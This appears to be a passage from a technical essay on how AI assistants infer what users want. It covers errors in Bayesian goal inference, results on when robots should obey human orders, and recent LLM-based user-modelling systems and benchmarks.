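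Other evidence can also help identify a person's goal. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and must call or fold. She calls. She may want Bob's money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is sensible under both. Seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards would normally show which one she has, although this again relies on assumptions about how people behave. Knowing how she reached her decision could also settle it.

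An assistant can ask users about their goals if it assumes that they usually say what they want. It may need to ask, because a positive β and a short list of goals still don't distinguish a claim from a dispute. The harder problem also returns for the user scrolling through videos at one in the morning. The assistant can't tell from the scrolling alone whether watching another video is a goal or a lapse, because that depends on what counts as a mistake.

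### Reading too much into an action

In the second kind of failure, the evidence could distinguish the goals, but the assistant misreads it. Suppose the user's true β is 1 and the assistant assumes 3. A receipt search should multiply the odds of the claim over the trip by about 3.3, but this assistant multiplies them by 21. After one search, it gives the trip a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.12. The error compounds with each search. After three, the assistant gives the trip a probability of about 1 in 22,000 instead of about 1 in 80.

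This can change what the assistant does. Suppose closing the user's travel tabs to tidy the screen saves a minute if the user isn't planning a trip, but costs them 20 minutes of finding everything again if they are. With β at 1, closing the tabs after one search loses an expected 1.4 minutes. With β at 3, the assistant expects to save 0.6 minutes, so it closes them. It makes the same mistake as an assistant that committed to the claim, even though it weighed every goal.

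A wrong β does limited damage in the long run here. Someone planning a trip opens the calendar more often than they search for receipts, so the assistant should eventually identify the trip. Systematic errors can be worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference that uses the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumes softmax, and finds that the wrong assumption does much more harm than the differences between types of irrationality.

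In one of its examples, a short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because they don't look far enough ahead to notice another at the top. An observer who assumes softmax concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, even though the person never compared them.

### Options the user never considered

The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the calendar had crashed, the user could only search, whatever their goal was. The search would then give no information about the goal, and the probability of the trip should stay at 0.3. An assistant that doesn't know about the crash would lower it to 0.12.

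Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. The robot then acted on the average objective. The table shows how much reward it lost on average compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

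| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the typical error did no harm. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is exactly zero if the person makes the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. The average is zero because swapping the two sets then turns every loss into an equal gain.

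The last row is much worse because of a few extreme cases, the largest with a loss of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person chooses the least bad of several poor routes, but the robot's list contains only that route and better ones. The robot sees the person choose the worst route on its list and infers the opposite of the truth, for example that they like lava and long journeys. Averaging over the posterior can't correct this, because the posterior has moved in the wrong direction. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, since assuming too many did less damage than assuming too few.

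### A goal missing from the list

A goal that isn't on the list has a prior of zero, so it can never gain probability. Suppose the user is preparing a tax return, which the assistant hasn't considered. They search for the receipt and then open a tax spreadsheet. Opening the spreadsheet has a probability of 0.01 under each of the three listed goals, so the posterior stays at 0.63, 0.12 and 0.25, even though this action is the strongest sign that something is wrong.

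*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) identifies a general weakness of methods that track uncertainty. They estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

A goal missing from the program's list can also limit what the user can do. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyse the shared autonomy method of Javdani and colleagues in open space, where only the program moves the arm. With two cups on the list, the pulls towards them always bring the arm to the line between them, and the user's steering only changes which part of the line it approaches, so someone who wants a spoon behind the arm can't reach it.

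If the spoon is between the cups, the person can reach it only by steering so that the pulls toward the cups balance. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. In Javdani and colleagues' own experiments, the person's commands also moved the arm, so people could counteract the robot's assistance.

### Users who misunderstand the system

An observer may also wrongly assume that the person knows how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people whose actions would make sense if their beliefs were true. Their method uses a person's behavior on tasks with known goals to estimate what they believe about the effects of their actions, then uses those beliefs to interpret what they do when the goal is unknown.

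Twelve people tested this in a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. According to the method, their actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower version of the game. For each command, the program then estimated where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. With this help, players landed between the flags significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

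The known goals are essential because the same behaviour could come from an unusual goal or an unusual belief. One known task isn't enough, since a belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain anything the person did. In a simulated grid, a method that learned goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method. On the desktop, the assistant could look back at claims the user eventually submitted. If the user had often started with the discontinued form, they probably believed it still worked.

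*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) infers goals and beliefs together by weighting every combination of a goal and a starting situation. It assumes that the person being watched knows the true situation, so the method helps when the observer knows less than that person, but not when that person is mistaken.

### Whether a point estimate is more robust

If a posterior can be this wrong, a simpler estimate might hold up better. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) provides some support for this. In the paper's setup, a person who sometimes makes mistakes gives a robot a series of orders. The robot treats the orders as evidence about the person's reward function, then decides whether to obey. If the robot's model is right, maximising the posterior mean reward does at least as well on average as always obeying. A robot that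 maximises this reward always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational.

Milli and colleagues compare this Bayesian robot with a maximum-likelihood robot, which ignores the prior and picks the reward function that makes the orders most probable. They prove that the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order whenever at least one robot that acts on an estimated reward function would, provided its estimates can't grow too large. The Bayesian robot may override the first order if its prior is strongly against that order.

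They also prove that a wrong β never changes what the maximum-likelihood robot does. If its β is twice the true value, its estimated rewards are half as large, but the ranking of actions stays the same. A wrong β can change what the Bayesian robot does, because β also determines how much weight it gives the human's orders relative to its prior.

Milli and colleagues call the maximum-likelihood robot robust for this reason, but robust here means only that its actions stay the same. They don't show that it earns more reward than the Bayesian robot when β is wrong. In the travel tabs example, a maximum-likelihood assistant closes the tabs after one search at any positive β, because the search is always less likely under the trip than under the other goals. An assistant that weighs the goals leaves the tabs open for any β up to about 2. Its behaviour depends on β, but it is often right when the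 maximum-likelihood assistant is wrong.

The theorem also requires the set of possible reward functions to include every rescaled version of each function. A list of goals with fixed payoffs doesn't meet this condition, so the maximum-likelihood goal can depend on β. If the user searches five times and opens the calendar three times, that goal is a claim or a dispute at β = 1 but the trip at β = 3.

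In simulations, Milli and colleagues also gave the maximum-likelihood robot an incorrect list of the features the person might care about. With extra features on the list, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct list, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. When features were missing, it disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than the always-obedient robot. They conclude that it's safer to include too many features than too few. They didn't test the Bayesian robot in these simulations, so the paper gives no evidence that a point estimate earns more under either kind of error.

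### Expecting users to teach

The previous section described how much an assistant can gain if users choose actions that inform it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the assistant is wrong about whether users are doing this. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, an ordinary walker uses the grass half the time, while someone trying to teach the robot always uses it.

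Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, and the walker stays on the pavement. If the robot assumes an ordinary walker, it raises the probability to 2/3. If it expects the walker to be teaching it, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and it is wrong whenever the grass is allowed and an ordinary walker happened to choose the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

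1. The person teaches and the robot expects it.
2. The person teaches and the robot doesn't expect it.
3. The person doesn't teach and the robot doesn't expect it.
4. The person doesn't teach and the robot expects it.

The first and last comparisons hold because each robot gives the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because the proof defines teaching as behaviour that does at least as well as ordinary behaviour when the robot doesn't expect teaching. So if the assistant is going to be wrong about whether a person is teaching, it is safer for it not to expect teaching.

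Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids where each of three tile colours could be safe or lose points. Some people knew that a learner would see their path. The robot that used a model of teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that used a model of ordinary behaviour was slightly, though not significantly, more accurate. Only 70% of those people fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. Simulations suggested that this variation explained only part of the result.

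The experiment scored each robot on whether its most likely reward function was correct, so it didn't test whether weighing all the reward functions would have reduced the damage.

A more accurate model of behaviour may not help the robot either. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts actions better can still be worse for inferring goals. In a version of their example, three people have goal A and six have goal B, and a third of each group take a certain action, so two of the three people who take it have goal B. An observer who knows these rates but thinks the goals are equally common gives B a probability of only 1/2. A second observer has the same false prior but also wrongly believes that two thirds of the people with goal B take the action, and gets the correct answer of 2/3 because the two errors cancel out.

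### The self-confirming error

An assistant can also mislead itself by treating its own help as evidence of the user's goal. Suppose it opens the expense form for the user after the receipt search. A user with a claim would open the form with probability 0.9, and any other user with probability 0.1. If the assistant updates as though the user had opened it, the probability of a claim rises from 0.63 to 0.94. If it then turns to the second page and makes the same mistake, the probability rises to 0.99, although the user has done nothing since the search.

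After the first of these updates, submitting the claim already seems to have an expected payoff of about 8.5, compared with 5.9 for collecting the receipts. The correct figures are still 0.7 and 5.3. An assistant that weighs every goal would therefore submit the claim, for the same reason as an assistant that had committed to it from the start.

Javdani and colleagues point out that a program in shared autonomy can easily treat its own help as evidence of the user's goal. A common shortcut infers the goal from the arm's starting and current positions, ignoring the user's commands in between. Once the program is helping, it causes some of that movement itself. It moves the arm towards the likely goal, then counts that movement as evidence and assigns the goal a higher probability.

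*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error in terms of cause and effect. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A system that has learned to imitate the expert, but doesn't know where the prize is, picks a box at random. If it treats this choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is inside, when the correct probability is still one half.

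The expert's choice is evidence because the location of the prize caused it. The system's own choice had no such cause, so the likelihood of that choice should be left out:

Mistaken update: P(goal | own action, result) ∝ P(goal) × P(own action | goal) × P(result | goal, own action)

Correct update: P(goal | own action, result) ∝ P(goal) × P(result | goal, own action)

The assistant should therefore update only on what the user does, including how they respond to its help. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a system that updates the probability of each goal using only the user's input.

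The likelihood of the user's response must still account for what the assistant did. Suppose the assistant opens the expense form and the user leaves it open. Users with a claim always do this, but 70% of other users do too, because they are busy. The probability of a claim should therefore rise only to 0.71. An assistant that treated leaving the form open the same as choosing to open it would again raise the probability to 0.94.

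Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more worrying version, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases are people's own actions, so besides ignoring the system's actions, the model has to recognise that the adverts influenced what people bought.

### Whether a wrong posterior is worth keeping

A badly calibrated posterior may be no better than a point estimate. The proof that weighing every goal never does worse than committing to one assumes that the posterior is right, so it doesn't apply here. Suppose the trip is ruled out and the true odds are 50 to 1 that the goal is a claim rather than a dispute. An assistant that weighs both goals but believes the odds are 5 to 2 collects the receipts, for a payoff of 6. One that commits to the claim submits it, for an average payoff of about 9.4.

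Neither design has a guarantee, as the objection says. But the assistant that commits would also submit if the true odds were 2 to 1, and would then average 0 instead of 6. Committing doesn't remove the error, because the most likely goal usually comes from the same faulty model. When the posterior is overconfident, the two designs often do the same thing, as with the travel tabs. In those cases, keeping the distribution doesn't help, but it doesn't cause the harm either.

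A stronger reason to keep the distribution is that it lets the assistant allow for errors in its model. For example, the assistant can treat β as unknown. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the probability of the trip after one search is 0.07, and closing the tabs has an expected payoff of −0.4, so the assistant leaves them open. It can then learn β from occasions when the user's goal later became clear. A single value of β may not suit every task, since people are more careful when more is at stake.

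The assistant can also add an "unknown goal" to its list. Suppose this goal has a prior of 0.1, the other priors are reduced in proportion, and every available action is equally likely under it. With two actions available, a receipt search lowers its probability to 0.07. If the user then opens the tax spreadsheet, one of five available actions, its probability rises to 0.61. The assistant doesn't know the payoffs for an unknown goal, so it should probably ask or do something harmless. Fu and colleagues allow for this case in their robot arm. A poor match between the joystick input and the proposed help may mean that the robot hasn't proposed the right goal, or that it has the right goal but is helping in the wrong way.

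Another remedy is to let old evidence fade, as Baker's switching rule does. Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the logarithm of each goal's probability by a number k between 0 and 1 before adding the new evidence. This stops the program's confidence from growing without limit but, unlike Baker's rule, it also fades the prior. At k = 0.8, five receipt searches would move the odds of a claim against a dispute from 5:2 to about 1.35:1, even though the searches are no evidence for either goal over the other.

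A more direct check is whether any listed goal explains the user's behaviour well. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her, an objective missing from the robot's list. An ordinary learner might infer that she wants the arm closer to the table. The proposed robot learns little from the push because that goal explains it poorly. In a user study, this method reduced unintended learning.

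Milli and colleagues propose a trial period for the maximum-likelihood robot. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

Whether a better model of the human helps depends on the kind of error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a small bias, chosen to be as damaging as possible, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so gradual improvements to the model should make the inferred reward more reliable.

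None of these checks will find a missing goal that calls for the same actions as a listed one. If the user with a tax return only searches for receipts, the claim explains every search well, so the unknown goal loses probability each time. The assistant would have to ask the user, or wait until the tax return requires something that a claim doesn't.

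## How present assistants represent what a user wants

Nobody could list every goal a person might have at a computer, so assistants that watch a real screen rarely start with a list of goals and a planner for each. Most pass screenshots to a language model and prompt it to describe what the user wants in a sentence, sometimes with a confidence score. The sentence can name a goal that no designer thought of, such as the tax return in the earlier example. But the same model generates the score, and nothing guarantees that it can be treated as a probability.

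### From screenshots to statements

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a general user model, or GUM, which stores inferred statements about one person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. While the paper was being written, the first author's GUM assigned 0.8 to the statement that the author was working on a particular section, and 0.5 to the statement that the author was struggling with the technical evaluation.

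The system builds the store in four steps:

1. A vision model transcribes what is on the screen and what the user does there. A filter then drops anything the user probably wouldn't want recorded.
2. A language model explains what the activity suggests about the user, writes a statement, and rates its confidence in the statement from 1 to 10.
3. The program searches the store for earlier statements on the same subject, favouring recent ones.
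4. If it finds any, the language model reads the old and new statements with the evidence for each, then writes a revised statement and a new confidence.

For example, the store might contain the statement that the user sometimes looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. A new observation, also with a confidence of 6, is that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model combines the two into the statement that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and gives it a confidence of 10.

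Shaikh and colleagues asked the language model for a rating rather than using the probabilities it assigns to its own words, because those probabilities are often overconfident.

### How well calibrated the numbers are

In the first test, 18 people each gave the system their last 200 emails and marked a sample of its statements as true or false. They marked 76% as true. Shaikh and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). The system scored 0.17, where lower is better.

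They call this well calibrated, but a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.18. In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. The participants judged 79% of the statements true, and the Brier score was 0.28. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.79 would have scored about 0.17, and giving every statement 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

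The ratings are still informative. Every email statement with a confidence of 10 was true, and in both studies most of the error came from ratings that were too low. A designer could therefore correct each rating by replacing it with the share of statements at that rating that turn out to be true. This would require users to mark a fair number of statements, and the studies' samples of 18 and five people are small for calculating such corrections.

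Shaikh and colleagues consider underconfidence the better error, since an assistant that wrongly assumes it knows someone's preferences would lose their trust. That makes sense when the statement is a reason to act, but it's less reassuring when the statement is a reason not to. In the receipt example, submitting the claim has an expected payoff of only 0.7, mostly because of the 0.25 probability that the user is disputing the charge. If the assistant rated that probability at 0.1 and kept the other numbers the same, submitting would seem to be worth 3.7.

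Good ratings also depend on finding the right earlier evidence. When the researchers removed the search step and let the model revise only the most recent statements, accuracy hardly changed (73%), but the Brier score rose to 0.36. They suspect that related emails often arrive far apart, so the reduced version couldn't connect them.

### Deciding whether to interrupt

Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on this store, does use its numbers to decide what to do. For each suggestion, the language model estimates the probability P that the user would find it valuable. It also estimates the benefit B of a useful suggestion, the cost C₁ of an unwanted one, and the cost C₂ of staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. Gumbo interrupts when the expected payoff of doing so is higher than that of staying silent:

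P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

This is the same as requiring P to exceed C₁ ÷ (B + C₁ + C₂), so the threshold rises with C₁, the cost of a mistaken interruption. The rule is weak because one model estimates all four numbers. If the model sets C₂ to the benefit the user misses, it counts that benefit in both B and C₂. When B, C₁ and C₂ are all equal, Gumbo then interrupts at any probability above one third, although the threshold should be one half.

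The rule also compares each suggestion only with making no suggestion. Submitting the claim passes because its value of 0.7 is above zero, even though collecting the receipts is worth 5.3. Gumbo does rank its suggestions, and it avoids steps it can't undo. For example, after the first author received a wedding invitation, Gumbo looked for places to rent a suit but didn't order one. Avoiding irreversible steps probably does more to prevent serious mistakes than the formula does.

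Too many suggestions still got through, so the researchers capped them at one a minute. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two of the five wanted to keep the system after the study. The weaker suggestions often came too early or too late, proposing something the user was already doing or had done.

### Whether a written confidence is a posterior

The probabilities in a posterior add up to one because the candidate goals are alternatives. GUM rates each statement separately, and many of its statements can be true together, such as that the user has a wedding to attend and that the user needs a suit, so their ratings need not add up to one. But the same method would rate alternatives such as "filing a claim" and "disputing the charge" separately too, and could give them 0.8 and 0.5. A designer could divide each rating by their total, but the result would be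 a posterior only if the list of goals were complete and the original ratings were in the right proportion.

A more serious difference is how the two methods update on evidence. Inverse planning keeps the odds of a claim versus a dispute at 5 to 2 however often the user searches, because the search is equally likely under both. GUM prompts a language model to rate its confidence directly from the evidence, without having it estimate how likely that evidence is under each goal. Shaikh and colleagues write that a language model's use of its context can be "loosely interpreted as Bayesian updates", but nothing in the procedure stops the rating for the claim from rising with every search.

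A direct test would be to show the model one receipt search, then five, and check whether the ratio between its ratings for the claim and the dispute changes. The published evaluation measured whether the statements were true and how well the ratings matched their accuracy, and a system could do well on both measures without passing this test.

A system that doesn't model where its evidence comes from can misjudge what a user wants. GUM, for example, read a phishing email in one participant's inbox and inferred, with fairly high confidence, that the participant was interested in the email's subject. Someone else's email is weak evidence of what its recipient wants, because the recipient's goals didn't cause it. This is harder to overlook when the system has to estimate a likelihood, the probability of the email given the recipient's goals, than when it is asked only for a single confidence.

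An advantage of GUM's looser procedure is that the language model can lower a confidence score of 10 when it sees contrary evidence, whereas Bayes' rule can never change a probability of one or zero. GUM also gives each statement a decay score, so that its search returns passing concerns, such as a bug the user is fixing, less often as they age. This helps GUM follow a user who changes tasks. Unlike Baker's switching rule, however, the decay score doesn't make an old statement less certain.

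### Three systems from 2026

GUM at least keeps a number for each statement. Later systems for predicting what a user wants mostly don't.

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can look at a recording of about 32 screenshots and recommend what the user will want done next. Some of the 100 recordings contain only idle browsing, and the rest mix it with several tasks. The model answers with a list of intentions, which should be empty if the user isn't trying to do anything.

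In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) predict what a phone user will want to do next. Their real data come from 90 people whose phones prompted them to describe their intention whenever they switched apps. These descriptions are better evidence than an outsider's guess. Language models generated more than four fifths of the 72,511 intentions in the full collection, but the test data are all real. The best model picked the right category for the next intention, out of about 120, 54% of the time.

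In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built a desktop assistant called Coco, which uses GUM's method for its long-term memory. Coco's model describes what the user has just done, names a likely immediate goal, gives a reason for or against helping, and then decides whether to help. Coco learns from whether people accept or dismiss its offers.

| | What the system produces | Stated probability | What the score measures |
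|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | A list of intentions, possibly empty | None | Matches with the correct list, reduced for false suggestions |
| Yan and colleagues | One next intention and its category | None in the prediction; an optional second prompt adds a confidence | Similarity to the recorded intention, and whether the category is right |
| Shao and colleagues | One intention and a yes or no | None | Whether the yes or no is right |

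The most striking failures on PIRA-Bench occur when models infer a goal when the user has none. The best model scored 28 out of 100, while people scored 90. The benchmark multiplies accuracy by 1 ÷ (1 + ln(1 + n)), where n is the average number of intentions the model suggests for a recording that contains only idle browsing. The published figures imply that the best-scoring model made about 1.7 such suggestions per recording. GPT-5.2, without the memory system that Chai and colleagues designed, made about 8, and people made 0.04. With the memory system, 92% of GPT-5.2's suggestions for the other recordings were correct when the idle screenshots were removed, compared with 51% when they were left in.

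These models are a generation behind the current ones, which may do better. In inverse planning terms, they behave as though "no particular goal" had a prior close to zero, and weighing the other goals carefully wouldn't correct that.

On the first day of a week-long study, six of the ten people using the assistant Coco received no suggestion they found helpful. Over the week, Coco's average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. F1 combines the share of offers that people wanted with the share of wanted help that the assistant offered. The study could count a missed opportunity only when someone asked Coco for help directly, so the true scores are probably lower.

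### What the scores reward

None of the main scores gives credit for stating uncertainty. After the receipt search, a system that gave the claim a probability of 0.63 would score the same as one that treated it as certain, if both named the claim.

A system that produces a list can hedge by naming more than one goal, which sometimes raises its expected F1 score. If exactly one goal is correct, naming one gives an F1 of 1 or 0, and naming two gives 2/3 if either is right. For the receipt search, naming only the claim scores 0.63 on average, while naming both the claim and the dispute scores 0.88 × 2/3 ≈ 0.59. The answer with the highest expected score therefore leaves out the dispute, the goal that makes submitting the claim a bad idea. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, naming the top two goals would score 0.57 on average, compared with 0.45 for naming only the most likely one.

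Scoring yes-or-no decisions by F1 sets a probability threshold for offering help. F1 is twice the number of welcome offers divided by the sum of the number of offers and the number of times the user wanted help. One more offer, welcome with probability p, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is more than half the current F1. Coco's best F1 on the benchmark its designers built was 0.48. At that score, an offer raises F1 on average if its probability of being welcome is above 0.24, however annoying an unwanted offer is. The version of Coco that reached this score had a false alarm rate of 25%, compared with 5% before it adapted.

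Yan and colleagues compare the predicted intention with the recorded one by turning both sentences into vectors and measuring the angle between them. This measure can reward vague predictions. When the model is unsure, the answer with the best expected similarity points towards the average of the possible intentions' vectors, weighted by their probability. "Deal with the hotel charge" might therefore score higher on average than either "file a claim for it" or "dispute it". Such a compromise may suit neither goal, but it does no harm until the assistant acts on it.

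The benchmarks also remove many of the cases in which uncertainty would matter most. PIRA-Bench keeps an intention only if at least two of three annotators inferred it. If all three inferred different goals, the correct list would be empty, and a model would lose points for suggesting any of them. Shao and colleagues had a language model play users with different attitudes to help to generate their labels, and kept an example only if two more runs gave the same label. These filters make the labels more reliable, but a benchmark made of clear cases can't measure how well an assistant handles unclear ones.

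### A confidence cut-off in use

Yan and colleagues also tested a second prompt that asks a model to rate its confidence in the predicted intention from 0 to 1. The assistant discards any prediction rated below 0.60. The table converts their results into outcomes per 100 predictions.

| Cut-off | Suggestions made | Completed what the user wanted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22.7 | 77.3 |
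| 0.60 | 40 | 11.8 | 28.2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The confidence ratings are informative, since the success rate rises from 23% to 29% and then 35% as the cut-off rises. But about two thirds of predictions rated 0.80 or higher, a range labelled "safe to push" in the prompt, still failed. Some of those failures come from carrying out the task rather than from misreading the user, as the assistant completed only 48% of tasks even when given the true intention. The rating is also meant to cover both relevance and whether the suggestion contains enough detail to carry out, so a low rating doesn't show which one is missing.

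A cut-off of 0.60 prevents about 49 failures but also about 11 successes. That is worthwhile if a failure harms the user more than about 22% as much as a success helps. Raising the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.80 is worthwhile only if that figure is above about 36%. A fixed cut-off therefore suits some kinds of help and not others. The harm from a wrong song suggestion might be below both thresholds, and the harm from a wrong expense claim might be far above them.

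When a prediction fails the test, the assistant makes no suggestion. It has no second guess about the user's intention to fall back on, and it can't look for an action that would help under several possible intentions. Yan and colleagues plan to compare their single suggestion with a short list of candidates.

### How design research treats intent

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns across the systems in 198 papers, selected from 1,352 records in eleven human-computer interaction venues between January 2016 and August 2026. It concludes that existing mechanisms tend to turn uncertain intent into a single interpretation and then act on it. It names GUM as a system that has begun to move away from this.

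They don't report how many of the 198 systems do this, so the claim is best read as the judgment of people who have read the papers. The corpus covers only open-ended creative work such as writing, coding and design, and leaves out tools for monitoring or analysis. Two of them independently coded a quarter of the papers and then split the rest, so only one person classified each remaining paper. In *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, a short position paper with no experiments, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) similarly find limited progress in using uncertainty estimates in assistants that act without being asked.

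Ram and colleagues also describe three reasons why a request can be incomplete: the user may not care about a detail, may have an answer in mind without having said it, or may not have decided yet. The reason affects whether there is a goal to infer at all. A posterior over goals fits the user who has an answer in mind. For a user who hasn't decided, many systems show several options and let the user choose. These systems keep several interpretations open for a while, but they leave the user to weigh them.

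Showing options also carries a risk because, as Ram and colleagues warn, people may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. Their choice would then look like evidence of what they had wanted all along.

Almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative wish from a firm intention. How committed a user is to a goal is separate from how sure the system is that it has identified the goal. An assistant could be 95% sure that a user is thinking about disputing a charge when the user hasn't decided to dispute it. Ram and colleagues propose that the assistant offer a preview or a suggestion in such a case, and carry out the task only when the user is committed to it.

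### When to ask

A single confidence figure is a poor guide to whether an assistant should ask the user a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent told to find a shirt. The agent may report low confidence because hundreds of shirts look alike, in which case it should search more carefully, or because the user never mentioned a size, in which case it should ask.

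Matsnev's method has the language model write two numbers at every step. One is its confidence that its chosen action will help complete the task as it understands it. The other is its uncertainty about the request, from 0 for fully specified to 1 for missing critical details. When the uncertainty reaches a set threshold, the agent asks the user. Both numbers and the reasons for them stay in the agent's history, so it can use them at later steps.

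To test this, Matsnev removed necessary details from half the tasks in an online shopping benchmark and a simulated household benchmark. The agent should ask for the missing details and carry out the other tasks without asking. Across five language models, splitting the confidence in two raised the average F1 for asking on the household tasks by 73% compared with an agent that reported one confidence figure, and by 36% compared with one that also remembered its earlier figures. The agent with split confidence did best with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks.

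These percentages are relative, and F1 penalises needless questions only lightly on this test. Because half the tasks lack details, an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67. F1 penalises failing to ask a necessary question more than asking a needless one, about twice as much at a score of 0.67, but that ratio comes from the formula, not from how much each mistake matters to the user. An unnecessary question about size takes a few seconds to answer, while the user has to post back a wrong shirt. The balance can shift for an assistant that watches all day, because the seconds spent answering its questions add up.

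Uncertainty about the request also differs from the value of information. If company policy allows an assistant only to collect receipts, the assistant has no reason to ask about the user's goal, however unclear it is. Matsnev's threshold would trigger the question anyway, because the second number measures what the user left out, not whether the answer would change what the assistant does.

An and colleagues propose a further distinction, between uncertainty that comes from too little data and uncertainty that comes from a person whose choices vary. Suppose one user has filed one claim and one dispute, and another has filed 100 of each. A simple estimate gives each user an even chance of filing a claim or a dispute next. If each then files another claim, and the assistant started with no view about how common claims are, the estimated probability that the next filing is a claim rises to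 0.60 for the first user but only to about 0.502 for the second. The assistant can therefore still learn a lot about the first user's habits from further observation, but almost nothing about the second's.

They conclude that an assistant shouldn't keep asking someone whose preferences really vary, and they suggest letting users set a budget for questions. This is good advice for questions about habits, such as whether someone usually wants the blinds closed. It applies less well to questions about what someone is trying to do at the moment. The second user may work on claims and disputes equally often for years and still know which one they are working on this afternoon, so "Is this for a claim?" remains just as useful after the assistant has asked it many times.
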